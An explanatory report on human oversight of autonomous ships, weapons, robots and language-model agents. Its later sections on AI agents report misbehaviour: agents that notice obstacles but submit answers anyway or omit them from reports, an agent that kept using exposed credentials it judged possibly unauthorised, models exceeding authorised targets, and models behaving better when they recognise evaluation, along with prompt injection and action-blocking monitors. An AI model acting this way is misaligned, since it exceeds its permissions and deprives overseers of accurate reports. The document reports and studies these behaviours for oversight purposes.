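Suppose T is ten minutes and the software can't steer through a fishing fleet. At 16 knots, a fleet six nautical miles ahead is more than 22 minutes away, so the ship can call for help in time and satisfies the condition. If a boat that also needs an operator's judgement first appears one nautical mile ahead, L is less than four minutes and the ship doesn't satisfy the condition.

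The main weakness of the idea is that the system can check the condition only for situations it can predict, and it can't predict an encounter with a boat its radar hasn't detected. Rødseth suggests limits on the weather, the size of objects the sensors must identify, and the number and distance of nearby ships. But a limit on the number of ships counts only those the sensors have detected. Limits on the conditions that degrade detection seem safer. In rough seas, for instance, the ship could slow down or call for a human lookout even if the radar screen is empty.

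Rødseth also hoped that constrained autonomy would make ships easier to test, because the designer can hand the rarest situations to a person instead of proving that the software copes with them. This does reduce testing, but it leaves people with the situations they have practised least. Rødseth acknowledged that he and his team had not studied whether the approach helps operators keep track of what is going on, and that he didn't yet know how easily engineers could set the limits.

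### How long does a captain need?

Wróbel and colleagues tried to estimate T from ordinary ships. They reasoned that a ship already runs autonomously from the captain's point of view. A junior officer steers it until something goes wrong, then calls the captain, who has to get to the bridge, work out what is happening and take over. In their online survey of 47 qualified captains, 38 had been called to the bridge in an emergency, on average about 11 times in their careers.

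The table gives their average answers in minutes.

| Type of call | Time to reach the bridge and understand the situation | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Routine calls in general | 6.1 | – |
| Emergencies in general | 2.9 | – |
| Most recent emergency | 3.2 | 10.3 |
| Most stressful emergency | 3.1 | 8.1 |

In the most stressful cases, captains had on average about five minutes left after they understood the situation, but a designer can't set T from an average. Nine of the 47 captains said they need five minutes in an emergency, during which a container ship at 18 knots covers 1.5 nautical miles. The longest times given were ten minutes for an emergency and 30 for a routine call. Years of service had almost no correlation with the time needed (−0.007), so an owner can't solve the problem by hiring more experienced captains.

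A remote operator doesn't have to climb the stairs from a cabin. Wróbel and colleagues cite studies that suggest someone already in the control room needs around 20 seconds or more to respond, which fits Rødseth and Wennersberg's later estimate of less than a minute. But a crewless ship has no junior officer to brief the operator, who has to depend on alarms, cameras and data, at least at first. In the most stressful emergencies, captains of crewed ships rated the junior officer's handover as effective in 27 of 37 cases and the bridge alarms in only 18.

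The answers about fire are the most useful for anyone writing a list of operating limits. None of the respondents who named fire as their most stressful call had listed it earlier in the questionnaire among the most frequent reasons for a call. A designer who asks sailors what usually goes wrong will hear about collisions, machinery and weather, and may leave fire off the list.

This is weak evidence for a safety limit. The captains answered from memory, they were a tiny, self-selected sample, and calls that ended in disaster are probably under-represented. Wróbel and colleagues also don't separate calls in the open ocean from calls near the coast, so the survey can't show that captains get more time in open water.

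### The first international code

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted its first code for autonomous ships in May 2026. The code took effect on 1 July and is voluntary for now (IMO, *New international framework will regulate ships*, 2026). It covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more (U.S. Coast Guard, *Adoption of the International Code*, 2026), and IMO invites governments to apply it to smaller ones where practicable.

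IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) sets the same standard everywhere, the level of safety expected of a conventional ship, and doesn't class the open sea as easy or harbours as hard. Each ship needs an "operational envelope", which describes where it may go, in what weather, traffic and radio coverage, and how those limits change between modes of operation on a single voyage. Each automated system on board also has its own operational design domain, much as a self-driving car does, and should be able to detect whether it is operating within that domain.

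If one system leaves its domain but the ship as a whole can still cope, the ship is in a degraded state and may continue. If the ship leaves its envelope, it should enter a fallback state that its designers have defined and assessed in advance. A contingency plan covers cases in which the fallback isn't enough. The Code gives "no more than 'X' ships within six nautical miles" as an example of a traffic limit. IMO leaves X for the applicant to propose and the ship's flag state to accept, so two countries could approve quite different numbers for ships using the same strait.

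The provisions on people vary much less with the setting. Whatever the mode of operation, a human master is responsible for the ship at all times and must have the means to intervene. The master may work from shore, but should be on board if anyone else is. Several masters can share a voyage if only one is in charge at a time. Each needs enough time to understand the situation before taking over.

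A remote operations centre needs a certificate for each ship it operates. Its staff should have at least the qualifications that international rules require of seafarers, and they must know when a ship has left its operating envelope. Only one location may control a ship at a time, and a failure at the centre must not put the ship in an unsafe state. If a centre approved for one ship takes on a second, the authority may need to review the approval.

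The Code's most demanding provision is that the crew and remote operators responsible for a ship should "always be able and prepared to take over" its autonomous functions, without risk to the task. This applies in mid-ocean as much as in port. They should also have "ample time" to understand the situation first, but IMO doesn't specify how long that is. An owner can therefore supervise a ship more lightly in open water, but the Code appears to rule out Rødseth's full autonomy with nobody on call.

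IMO plans to gather experience with the voluntary code, adopt a binding version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032. Several delegations thought this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session*.

### From open sea to harbour

Suppose a crewless cargo ship's software is approved to navigate only when no more than three other vessels are within six nautical miles. The table gives invented but plausible figures for four hazards on one voyage.

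| Place | Hazard | Distance when detected (nautical miles) | Closing speed (knots) | Time left (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open sea | Cargo ship, head-on | 12 | 32 | 22.5 |
| Open sea | Drifting wooden boat | 1 | 16 | 3.8 |
| Coastal waters | Fishing boats, almost stationary | 4 | 14 | 17.1 |
| Harbour entrance | Ferry appearing from behind a breakwater | 0.5 | 20 | 1.5 |

In the open sea, the software steers and a master on shore waits for alerts. If taking over takes 3.1 minutes, as in the captains' most stressful emergencies, the master still has 19 minutes to deal with the oncoming cargo ship but only about 40 seconds to deal with the wooden boat, which is hardly enough to turn a large ship. Halving the speed to 8 knots would double the warning time for the boat to 7.5 minutes. The owner would probably not want to slow down for the whole crossing, but could do so where small boats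 are common and the waves are high enough to hide them.

Near the coast the ship approaches a group of five fishing boats. Under the limit its owner declared, the software should stop navigating alone once a fourth boat is within six miles, but the radar detects these boats only at four miles, so the ship can't check the limit. By the time the fourth boat appears on the screen, the ship has been outside its envelope for two miles, or nearly nine minutes. It would be better to switch modes at a fixed line on the chart, before the fishing ground begins, or to use radar on shore. Rødseth points out that shore equipment can often give a more accurate picture than the ship's own sensors.

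At the harbour entrance, an alert would come too late. The ferry arrives in 1.5 minutes, about half the time a captain needs to take over, so a person has to be in control already. Many ports also require a local pilot to come on board. Read literally, the rule about other people on board would then require the master to be on board too, so the remote master would hand over to another master who boards with the pilot. But the Code provides for rescued people to stay on a crewless ship and talk to the remote centre, so IMO can't have meant the rule to cover everyone. The binding version could clarify whom it covers.

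The harbour is the hardest part of this voyage to supervise from a distance, but a breakdown is easiest to recover from there because the ship is moving slowly, can anchor, and has tugs close by.

### Limits on autonomous weapons

The IMO's code leaves out warships, and no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. The general laws of war still apply to them, so attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, and take precautions.

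The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has called for additional binding rules on autonomous weapons since 2021. It wants to ban those whose effects their users can't sufficiently predict and those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it would limit the types of target, the area, duration and scale of use, and the situations in which armed forces may use them, for example by allowing them only where no civilians are present. It also wants people to supervise these weapons and be able to switch them off in time.

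Place and duration are limited because the person who activates such a weapon doesn't choose the exact target or the moment of attack. That person may correctly judge that an area is free of civilians, but this is more likely to change the longer the attack lasts and the larger the area it covers. Suppose civilian boats enter a patch of sea at random, once every ten hours on average. The chance that none enters is about 90 per cent over one hour and 9 per cent over 24 hours. If a patch twice as large gets twice as many boats, the chance falls to about 82 per cent for one hour and below 1 per cent for 24.

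The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, last revised substantially in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't specify what is appropriate, so the level can differ between weapons and settings. It requires realistic testing, and a weapon must either complete its attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions or stop or ask for further instructions. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some operator-supervised defences that protect crewed ships and bases from sudden attacks are exempt from this review.

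Both approaches use limits of time and place, but they differ on who sets them. The ICRC wants a treaty with outer limits that bind every country. The directive leaves the limits to the commander within the laws of war, and it doesn't automatically prohibit using these weapons where civilians are present. Supporters of treaty limits argue that a commander under pressure may choose too large an area, and that a department can rewrite its own policy. Supporters of the American approach argue that a fixed limit could rule out an accurate weapon when the alternative would kill more civilians. They also see a risk that an enemy would shelter among civilians for protection. The strength of these arguments depends partly on how well people can judge what is in an area, which seems likely to be easiest on open water.

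### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civil and military aircraft shared. About seven minutes later, the cruiser's crew, having mistaken the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter, shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

The airliner was climbing inside a civil air corridor and sending a civilian identification code. The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the cruiser's combat system had recorded the climb correctly, but crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards them and linked it to a code that Iranian military aircraft used. The crew radioed several warnings, but mostly on a military frequency that the airliner couldn't receive. The captain had about 3 minutes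 and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. That is only slightly longer than merchant captains say they need to reach the bridge and understand an emergency. He was already at his post, but also in the middle of another fight.

People made the decision at every step on Vincennes, so it was not an autonomous weapon, but its setting is relevant. A count of ships in the strait would have missed the 290 civilians overhead, as would a rule that treated the area as open water. A limit based on the presence of civilians works only if somebody counts all of them, including those who pass through for a few minutes.

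People draw opposite lessons about human control from the case. The computer had the right altitude and the humans got it wrong, which suggests giving more of the task to machines. But the radar couldn't tell an airliner from a fighter, so software acting on the same data might have fired too. The commanding officer of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had assessed the same aircraft and concluded that it was no threat. Having a person decide therefore didn't guarantee a good decision, because the outcome depended on what that person was told and how much else was going on.

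### The UN talks at the end of 2026

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus. The convention's review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). An expert group will instead spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an "instrument", and states will decide afterwards whether it is binding.

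The United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate treaty prohibitions. Russia argued that the laws of war already cover these weapons and that any talks must balance humanitarian concerns with national defence. Most participating governments replied that those laws weren't written for automated targeting decisions. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states behind a binding instrument, although Jurist describes them as either supporting one or open to negotiating one.

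The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the result a "significant step forward" and said the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The ICRC (2026), however, regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate.

Løvold (2026), who favours a treaty, traces the changes to the text in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. In the early hours of the last day, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone. The expert group can still propose limits on area, duration and the presence of civilians, but any country can block them.

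## Can AI agents tell when a task is beyond them?

A ship's owner can mark on a chart where the software should hand over control, but nobody can draw such a boundary for a software agent built on a language model, an AI that writes text and computer code. The agent works with files, accounts, websites and other people's data, and it might use much the same commands to rename holiday photos as to edit a company's customer records. Its operator can list the programs it may open, but that won't separate a routine request from one that depends on a missing file. Oversight therefore depends much more on whether the agent can recognise that it is stuck and then stops or asks.

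Clutter and exposure still have counterparts for AI agents. Much of the clutter is untrusted content, such as web pages and emails from strangers. The programmer Simon Willison worries less about agents deleting the wrong files by accident than about prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in content the agent reads. Unlike fog, which doesn't adapt to a car's software, this kind of clutter can be designed to fool a particular agent.

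Risk comes from irreversible actions and from work on live systems, which customers or staff are using. A command that harmlessly deletes a table from a test copy of a database could stop a shop from trading if run on the live one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer, made up only 0.8 per cent of a sample of nearly a million agent actions.

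### Approvals in test copies and live systems

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, normally asks for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users who click "approve" all day stop paying close attention. They can avoid the prompts by running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated space where its tools can't do dangerous things, or by switching the prompts off, which Anthropic calls unsafe in most situations. The sandbox is safe, but someone has to reconfigure it for each new capability.

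A developer can let an agent edit and test code freely in a sandboxed copy of the live system, but require a person to approve any change before it moves to the live system. This greatly reduces the live system's exposure to mistakes during the work, but it doesn't make the task easier. Code that works on the copy may still fail on the live system, since live data is often messier than test data.

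Some developers now have software review the actions first. Cursor, which makes another coding agent, uses a classifier that can block an action and send the agent an explanation, which often helps it find a safer way to continue. Cursor reports that only about 7 per cent of chats in this mode interrupt the user. Some of its business customers had previously seen about 40 per cent of actions blocked, though shares of chats and of actions aren't directly comparable. Claude Code has a similar option, auto mode. Willison thinks it is better than constant confirmation, but notes that it would still have failed to prevent the action in 11 per cent of cases.

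If 0.8 per cent of actions are irreversible, an agent that takes 500 actions takes about four irreversible ones. A person can carefully read requests to approve those four, though almost nobody will read requests for all 500. But the reviewing software has to pick out the right four, and some reversible actions, such as showing a patient's records to the wrong user, do harm that nobody can undo in practice.

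### Signals of trouble

An agent could also ask for help when it is likely to be wrong, which requires some measure of how likely that is. The simplest measure is stated confidence, where the operator asks the model for a percentage. This takes almost no extra work and can be done with any model. But Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, point out that stated confidence lacks a theoretical basis and becomes inflated and less reliable as the record of a long task grows.

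A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens and gives each possible next token a probability, so a series of improbable tokens can indicate uncertainty. Many leading models don't consistently provide these probabilities to outsiders. The probabilities also depend on wording. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) explains that "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer, but the model divides its probability between them.

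Agreement across repeated runs avoids this problem if someone compares the meanings of the answers. If an agent reaches the same result in nine runs out of ten, that result is more likely to be right than if it gets ten different ones. But running a long task ten times is expensive, and it may be impossible on a live system where, for example, each run would issue a customer another refund.

The remaining option is to train a separate predictor on past runs with known outcomes. Lin and colleagues describe one that uses features of the whole run and that its developers tested on eight benchmarks. Other predictors use a model's internal activity and can distinguish questions that nobody could answer from those that a larger model could. Because these predictors are trained on past runs, they may be less accurate on tasks unlike those runs.

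These signals need to be calibrated, which means that an agent succeeds at 80 per cent of the tasks for which its confidence is 80 per cent. They also need to rank successes above failures. An agent that succeeds at 60 per cent of its tasks and reports 60 per cent every time is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help anyone decide which tasks to check. AUROC measures how well a signal ranks successes above failures and, as with image detectors, random guessing scores 50 per cent.

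Oh and colleagues tested two models on simulated customer service for a shop and a telephone company. The table gives the results as percentages.

| Model and task | Tasks completed | AUROC of token probabilities | AUROC of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, shop | 50.9 | 59.7 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4.1, telephone company | 51.7 | 62.4 | 68.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5, shop | 44.7 | 46.9 | 52.3 |
| Kimi-K2.5, telephone company | 96.5 | 64.5 | 58.0 |

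The best result, 68.5 per cent, means stated confidence would be higher for a success than for a failure about two times out of three. For Kimi-K2.5 in the shop, both signals were close to chance. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, so newer models may do better. The last row is based on very few failures.

Agents also use uncertainty to decide whether to look something up. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) surveys several approaches. In the earliest, the model drafts an answer and calls a tool, such as a search engine, only if its uncertainty exceeds a threshold. Later researchers trained models on examples of when they do and don't need a tool, or corrected the model's probabilities before applying the threshold. Thresholds are simple but brittle, while training takes more resources but adapts better to a particular field.

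Zhang and colleagues find that most of this work covers whether to call a tool, not how to handle errors in its output. If a database returns last year's price, the agent may become more confident in a wrong answer. The right response also depends on the source of the uncertainty. An agent that lacks a fact can search for it, but no search will reveal which of two customers named Smith the user meant.

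### Errors over fifty steps

An agent that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time sounds reliable. If a task takes 50 steps, any error ruins it, and the errors are independent, the agent completes it with probability

0.98⁵⁰ = 36 per cent

Halving the error rate from 2 to 1 per cent raises this to 61 per cent. An agent that still errs at the 2 per cent rate but notices and repairs half of its mistakes gets the same benefit.

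Real errors aren't independent, because each step builds on earlier ones. Lin and colleagues use a coin toss to show how confidence that is reliable for single steps can still give the wrong figure for the whole task. Suppose an agent takes two steps, and both succeed only if the same coin toss lands heads. A confidence of 50 per cent is perfectly calibrated for each step. Multiplying the two gives 25 per cent, but the task succeeds half the time. If instead the first step succeeds only on heads and the second only on tails, each step still succeeds half the time, but the task always fails.

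The heads-heads case resembles an agent that either understands the request or misreads it at the start. Its steps tend to succeed or fail together, so multiplying their success rates underestimates how often the agent completes the whole task. Multiplying is also inaccurate for agents that retry, because a failed step no longer ruins the task.

Lin and colleagues then measured confidence at checkpoints during real runs, using four models and tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict failure better than a baseline that used only the current step number. This is probably because an agent still working at step 40 is often in trouble, whatever confidence it reports. Before paying for a confidence score, a company should check that it predicts failure better than a step counter.

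They also found that agents were overconfident late in the runs, but pooling all the checkpoints hid this. For example, suppose an agent reports 70 per cent confidence at 900 early checkpoints, where 75 per cent of the runs go on to succeed, and at 100 late ones, where only 25 per cent do. The overall success rate is (675 + 25) / 1,000 = 70 per cent, so the agent seems perfectly calibrated. But at the late checkpoints, where a supervisor most needs a warning, its confidence is 45 percentage points too high.

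### KnowNo and the threshold for asking

Even with a good signal, an agent needs a threshold for when to ask for help. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren et al., 2023) proposes a way to set one for robots. Its planner, KnowNo, uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns uncertain scores into a set of options with a known chance of containing the right one.

Suppose someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, one metal and one plastic. KnowNo uses a language model to list possible actions and give each a probability, then keeps every action above a threshold. If only one remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to choose.

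The threshold comes from calibration data, a collection of N example situations for which people have marked the right action. Each example gets a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right action, so a high score means that the model did badly. To keep the error rate at or below ε, the developer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at position

k = (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up

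If this score is q, the threshold is 1 − q. With 99 examples and an error rate of 10 per cent, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th score is 0.75, the robot keeps every action with a probability of at least 0.25. It asks for help when the metal bowl gets 0.48 and the plastic one 0.45, because it keeps both. If the plastic bowl gets 0.85 and the metal one 0.10, only the plastic bowl is left and the robot goes ahead. If the developer wanted at most 5 per cent errors and the 95th score was 0.90, the threshold would fall to 0.10 and the robot would ask in both cases.

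The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are poor. If the new situation comes from the same source as the 99 examples, its score is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 positions in the ranking. It therefore has at most a 10 per cent chance of falling after the 90th, so the right action stays in the set at least 90 per cent of the time. But poor probabilities make the sets larger, so the robot asks for help more often. For tasks with several steps, KnowNo scores each whole sequence by its least confident step, which avoids multiplying probabilities that aren't independent.

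The 90 per cent is an average over all situations, so the robot could be right 95 per cent of the time with bowls and 50 per cent with rarer objects. The figure also holds only if the person answers correctly and the robot doesn't drop the bowl.

The guarantee no longer holds when the new setting differs from the calibration data. In another kitchen, the model might rate the right action below 0.25 in 30 per cent of situations instead of 10 per cent. The right action would then be missing from the set three times as often, and whenever only one wrong action remained, the robot would carry it out without asking. The threshold would stay at 0.25 because it was calculated from the calibration data alone. Lin and colleagues note a related problem for agents, whose steps depend on their earlier ones and so don't behave like independent draws from one source.

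Statisticians had partial ways to correct for such shifts before KnowNo. One is to give more weight to the calibration examples that resemble the new setting. This works if the right action for a given situation hasn't changed and the developer knows how much more or less common each kind of situation has become. It can't help with situations that are missing from the calibration data.

Gibbs and Candès (2021) instead adjust the method as results come in. For a target error rate of 10 per cent, the rule is

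new ε = old ε + γ × (0.1 − miss)

where miss is 1 if the right action was missing from the set and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. After a miss, ε falls and the robot asks more. After a success, it rises slightly. With γ = 0.05 and a starting ε of 0.1, the miss rate over 1,000 decisions is guaranteed to be within 1.9 percentage points of the target, however the setting changes. But this too is an average, and many of the misses could come in the first hour in a new kitchen.

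The rule also requires someone to establish the right action after every decision, including those where the robot didn't ask for help. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao et al., 2024) relaxed this requirement for robots that learn from a person who gives feedback only some of the time. Later work has therefore replaced a guarantee that stops holding in a new setting with one that recovers there, provided that people keep checking some of the decisions. These methods are harder to apply to coding agents, because a programming task has no short list of actions from which someone can mark the right one.

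### Do agents ask when they should?

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues at the company Scale AI (2026), tested whether agents ask for missing information. The researchers took 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries, and put three to five obstacles in each. About 42 per cent of the obstacles were missing facts, 36 per cent were ambiguous requests and 22 per cent were contradictions. In one database task, for example, the agent had to count "quick pit stops" without being told what "quick" meant.

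The agent could ask questions of a simulated colleague, which was another language model. If a question targeted one of the obstacles, the colleague supplied the missing information; otherwise it replied that the question was irrelevant. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Queries, all information given | Queries, had to ask | Software, all information given | Software, had to ask |
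|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 69.1 | 9.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 84.7 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 67.3 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 67.3 | 2.0 |

The models could do most of the work but rarely found out everything they needed to know. In the query tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61 per cent of the obstacles. If it had the same independent chance of asking about each one, it would ask about all four in a typical task in only 14 per cent of attempts (0.61⁴ ≈ 0.14).

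An agent could find every obstacle by asking about everything, so Trinh and colleagues also measured precision, the share of questions that targeted a real obstacle. They combined it with recall, the share of obstacles that the agent asked about:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions and covers 80 per cent of the obstacles scores only 14.5 per cent if just 8 per cent of its questions are relevant. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest in the query tasks, at 57.5 per cent. GPT-5.4 asked about only 23 per cent of the obstacles. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked about 59 per cent, but nearly two-thirds of its questions were irrelevant.

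Most of the obstacles became visible only during the work. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61 per cent of them when it could look at the database, but only about 11 per cent when it had just the task description. A person who approves an agent's plan at the start, or an agent that asks all its questions first, will therefore miss many of the obstacles.

HiL-Bench probably exaggerates how often this weakness matters in ordinary work. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that agents almost never solved without asking, whereas many gaps in real tasks have a sensible default that a user would accept. All four models tested are also older than the best ones available in December 2026. But the benchmark does show that an agent can be good at a task and still bad at judging when to ask.

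Training can improve that judgement. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller open model, Qwen3 32B, with a reward of 0.3 for each relevant question, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and a final reward for the share of obstacles found. Its questions improved, and it solved more tasks. A version trained only on database queries also improved at software tasks, and one trained only on software tasks improved at database queries, which suggests that the model learned something more general than a list of typical gaps. However, each test had only 30 tasks.

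### Questions and interruptions in daily use

Anthropic found that its own agent, Claude Code, stops to ask users for clarification more often than they interrupt it, and asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, the most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35 per cent of stops. Another 13 per cent were to clarify vague or incomplete requests, and 12 per cent were to ask for missing passwords or access.

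Asking more on harder tasks is a good sign, but Anthropic cautions that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. A count of questions gives neither precision nor recall, in HiL-Bench's terms, because it doesn't show which questions were necessary or when the agent should have asked and didn't. Claude itself sorted the stops by reason, and Anthropic couldn't read the underlying conversations to check the sorting.

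As users gain experience, they let the agent run without approvals more often, from about 20 per cent of sessions among those with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupt more, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. They seem to move from approving each action (being "in the loop") to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed (being "on the loop"). Anthropic concludes that requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making agents safer.

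That conclusion suits a company that sells agents, though the evidence on approval fatigue supports it. But Anthropic also found that, among businesses and developers who build their own agents on Claude, people were involved in some way in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and only 67 per cent on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical in long tasks, and that experienced users take on more of the complex work. Both explanations are plausible, but human involvement still falls as tasks get harder. The true figures may be lower, because Claude sometimes counted a person as involved when nobody was.

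### Obstacles that agents notice but don't report

An agent can recognise an obstacle and carry on anyway. Trinh and colleagues classified the failures of Claude Opus 4.6. In 45 per cent of the failures where the agent departed from what the user wanted, it acknowledged in its written reasoning that it was stuck but still submitted an answer.

Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) measured this gap directly in *Agentic Self-Awareness*. They altered tasks to make them impossible or too unclear to complete, for example by asking the agent to recover eleven records when only five had ever existed. Some obstacles appeared only after the agent had started work. To succeed, the agent had to identify the obstacle, avoid making up a result, and formally abandon the task for the right reason.

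An agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 blocked computer tasks but met all the requirements in only 26 of those 54. In most of the other 28, a monitor searching the agent's reasoning would have found signs of trouble. This is more encouraging for supervisors than if the agent had failed to notice the obstacle, because a person or another program can act on what it wrote.

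Chen and colleagues then changed the agent's harness, the surrounding software that sets its instructions and stopping rules, without retraining the model. The success rate rose from 45 to 94 per cent on the 64 tasks used to choose the changes. But in simulated shop work, a harness chosen in the same way did no better on 32 new blocked tasks, handling 8 correctly before and after, while the number of feasible tasks completed fell from 19 to 9 out of 32. Choosing a harness only for giving up can therefore make an agent worse at its job. A harness chosen for both giving up and completing tasks still completed 19 feasible tasks and handled 10 blocked ones correctly, a gain too small to rely on.

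An agent that carries on may also exceed its permissions. Chen and colleagues cite OpenAI's investigation of a 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in which an agent acknowledged that using some exposed passwords or keys might be unauthorised, but the activity continued. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without the safeguards used in its products, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

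That is a large improvement on this test, but even zero failures in 100 trials would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to 3 per cent. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers GPT-6 Astra highly aware of being evaluated and reports that OpenAI found more signs of this in that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

An agent can stay within its permissions and still leave an obstacle out of its report. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception", but an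 omission alone doesn't show that a model intended to mislead.

Noticing a problem and reporting it are separate abilities, and a newer model can be worse at reporting than its predecessor even if it is better at other things. OpenAI says that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the number of unreported problems. An operator can also compare the agent's report with the automatic log of its commands. If the agent tried to open a missing file, the log will normally contain the error message, even if the agent doesn't mention it.

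## How many machines can one person supervise?

A car or software agent that requests help at the right moment still needs someone free to respond. The number of machines one person can supervise depends mainly on how often each machine needs help and how long the help takes, both of which can increase in difficult surroundings.

### Neglect time and interaction time

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, define the two quantities. Neglect time is how long a person can ignore a robot before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to bring it back to its best. While one robot works alone, the person can attend to others, so the fan-out is the number of interactions that fit into one neglect time, plus the original robot:

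fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If each machine runs well for 120 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention, the fan-out is 120/30 + 1 = 5. In a harder setting, the same machines might run well for only 30 seconds and then need 60 seconds of attention, which would reduce the fan-out to 30/60 + 1 = 1.5.

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, get the same figures from the share of a person's attention that one robot takes. In the easy setting that share is 30 / (30 + 120) = 20 per cent, so five robots use all of it. In the hard setting it is 67 per cent, which leaves a second robot only half the attention it needs.

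In a mixed fleet, one machine in trouble can limit how many machines a person can supervise. If one of the five machines moves into the hard setting, its supervisor has to return to it after 30 seconds, which is just long enough to help one of the others. The supervisor can now look after only two machines and has no time for the other three, even though those three haven't changed.

These figures are also upper limits, because they assume that the machines take turns. If the five easy machines instead need help at random moments, with the same average times, a standard queueing calculation with exponentially distributed times gives an average wait of about 37 seconds. At any moment, one of the five is typically waiting.

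### What happens in a more cluttered maze

Olsen and Wood tested the idea with simulated robots in their 2004 paper, *Fan-out*. Eight people at a time, each with 18 robots, raced to find ten targets in a maze, and the fastest won cash prizes. The simplest robot stopped at any obstacle, a better one bounced off and tried again, and the best planned a path around the obstacles it could see nearby. They measured fan-out as the average number of robots moving at once.

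Fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise, can be calculated from activity time instead of neglect time. Activity time is how long a robot makes progress after a command, whether or not anyone is watching it, and dividing it by interaction time gives the fan-out. The neglect-time formula divides the sum of neglect time and interaction time by interaction time. It gives the same result if the robot keeps working while the person deals with it, because activity time then equals that sum.

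The table compares mazes in which obstacles filled 22 and 35 per cent of the space.

| Robot | Activity time, 22% obstacles | Activity time, 35% obstacles | Fan-out, 22% obstacles | Fan-out, 35% obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at obstacles | 4.99 | 4.36 | 1.84 | 1.46 |
| Bounces off | 11.36 | 7.82 | 3.36 | 2.94 |
| Plans a path | 24.18 | 14.42 | 9.09 | 5.11 |

The fan-out of the robot that planned its path fell the most, by 44 per cent, compared with 21 per cent for the simplest robot. An operator who bases staffing on a capable machine's record in easy surroundings could therefore be badly short of people in harder ones. But the experiment was small and its robots never crashed or broke down, so the percentages probably don't apply to cars.

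Speed mattered too. When Olsen and Wood made the bouncing robot five times as fast, its fan-out fell from 4.44 to 1.62 because it reached the next obstacle sooner. Slowing machines down gives a supervisor more time, but Olsen and Goodrich point out that it can also reduce the work done.

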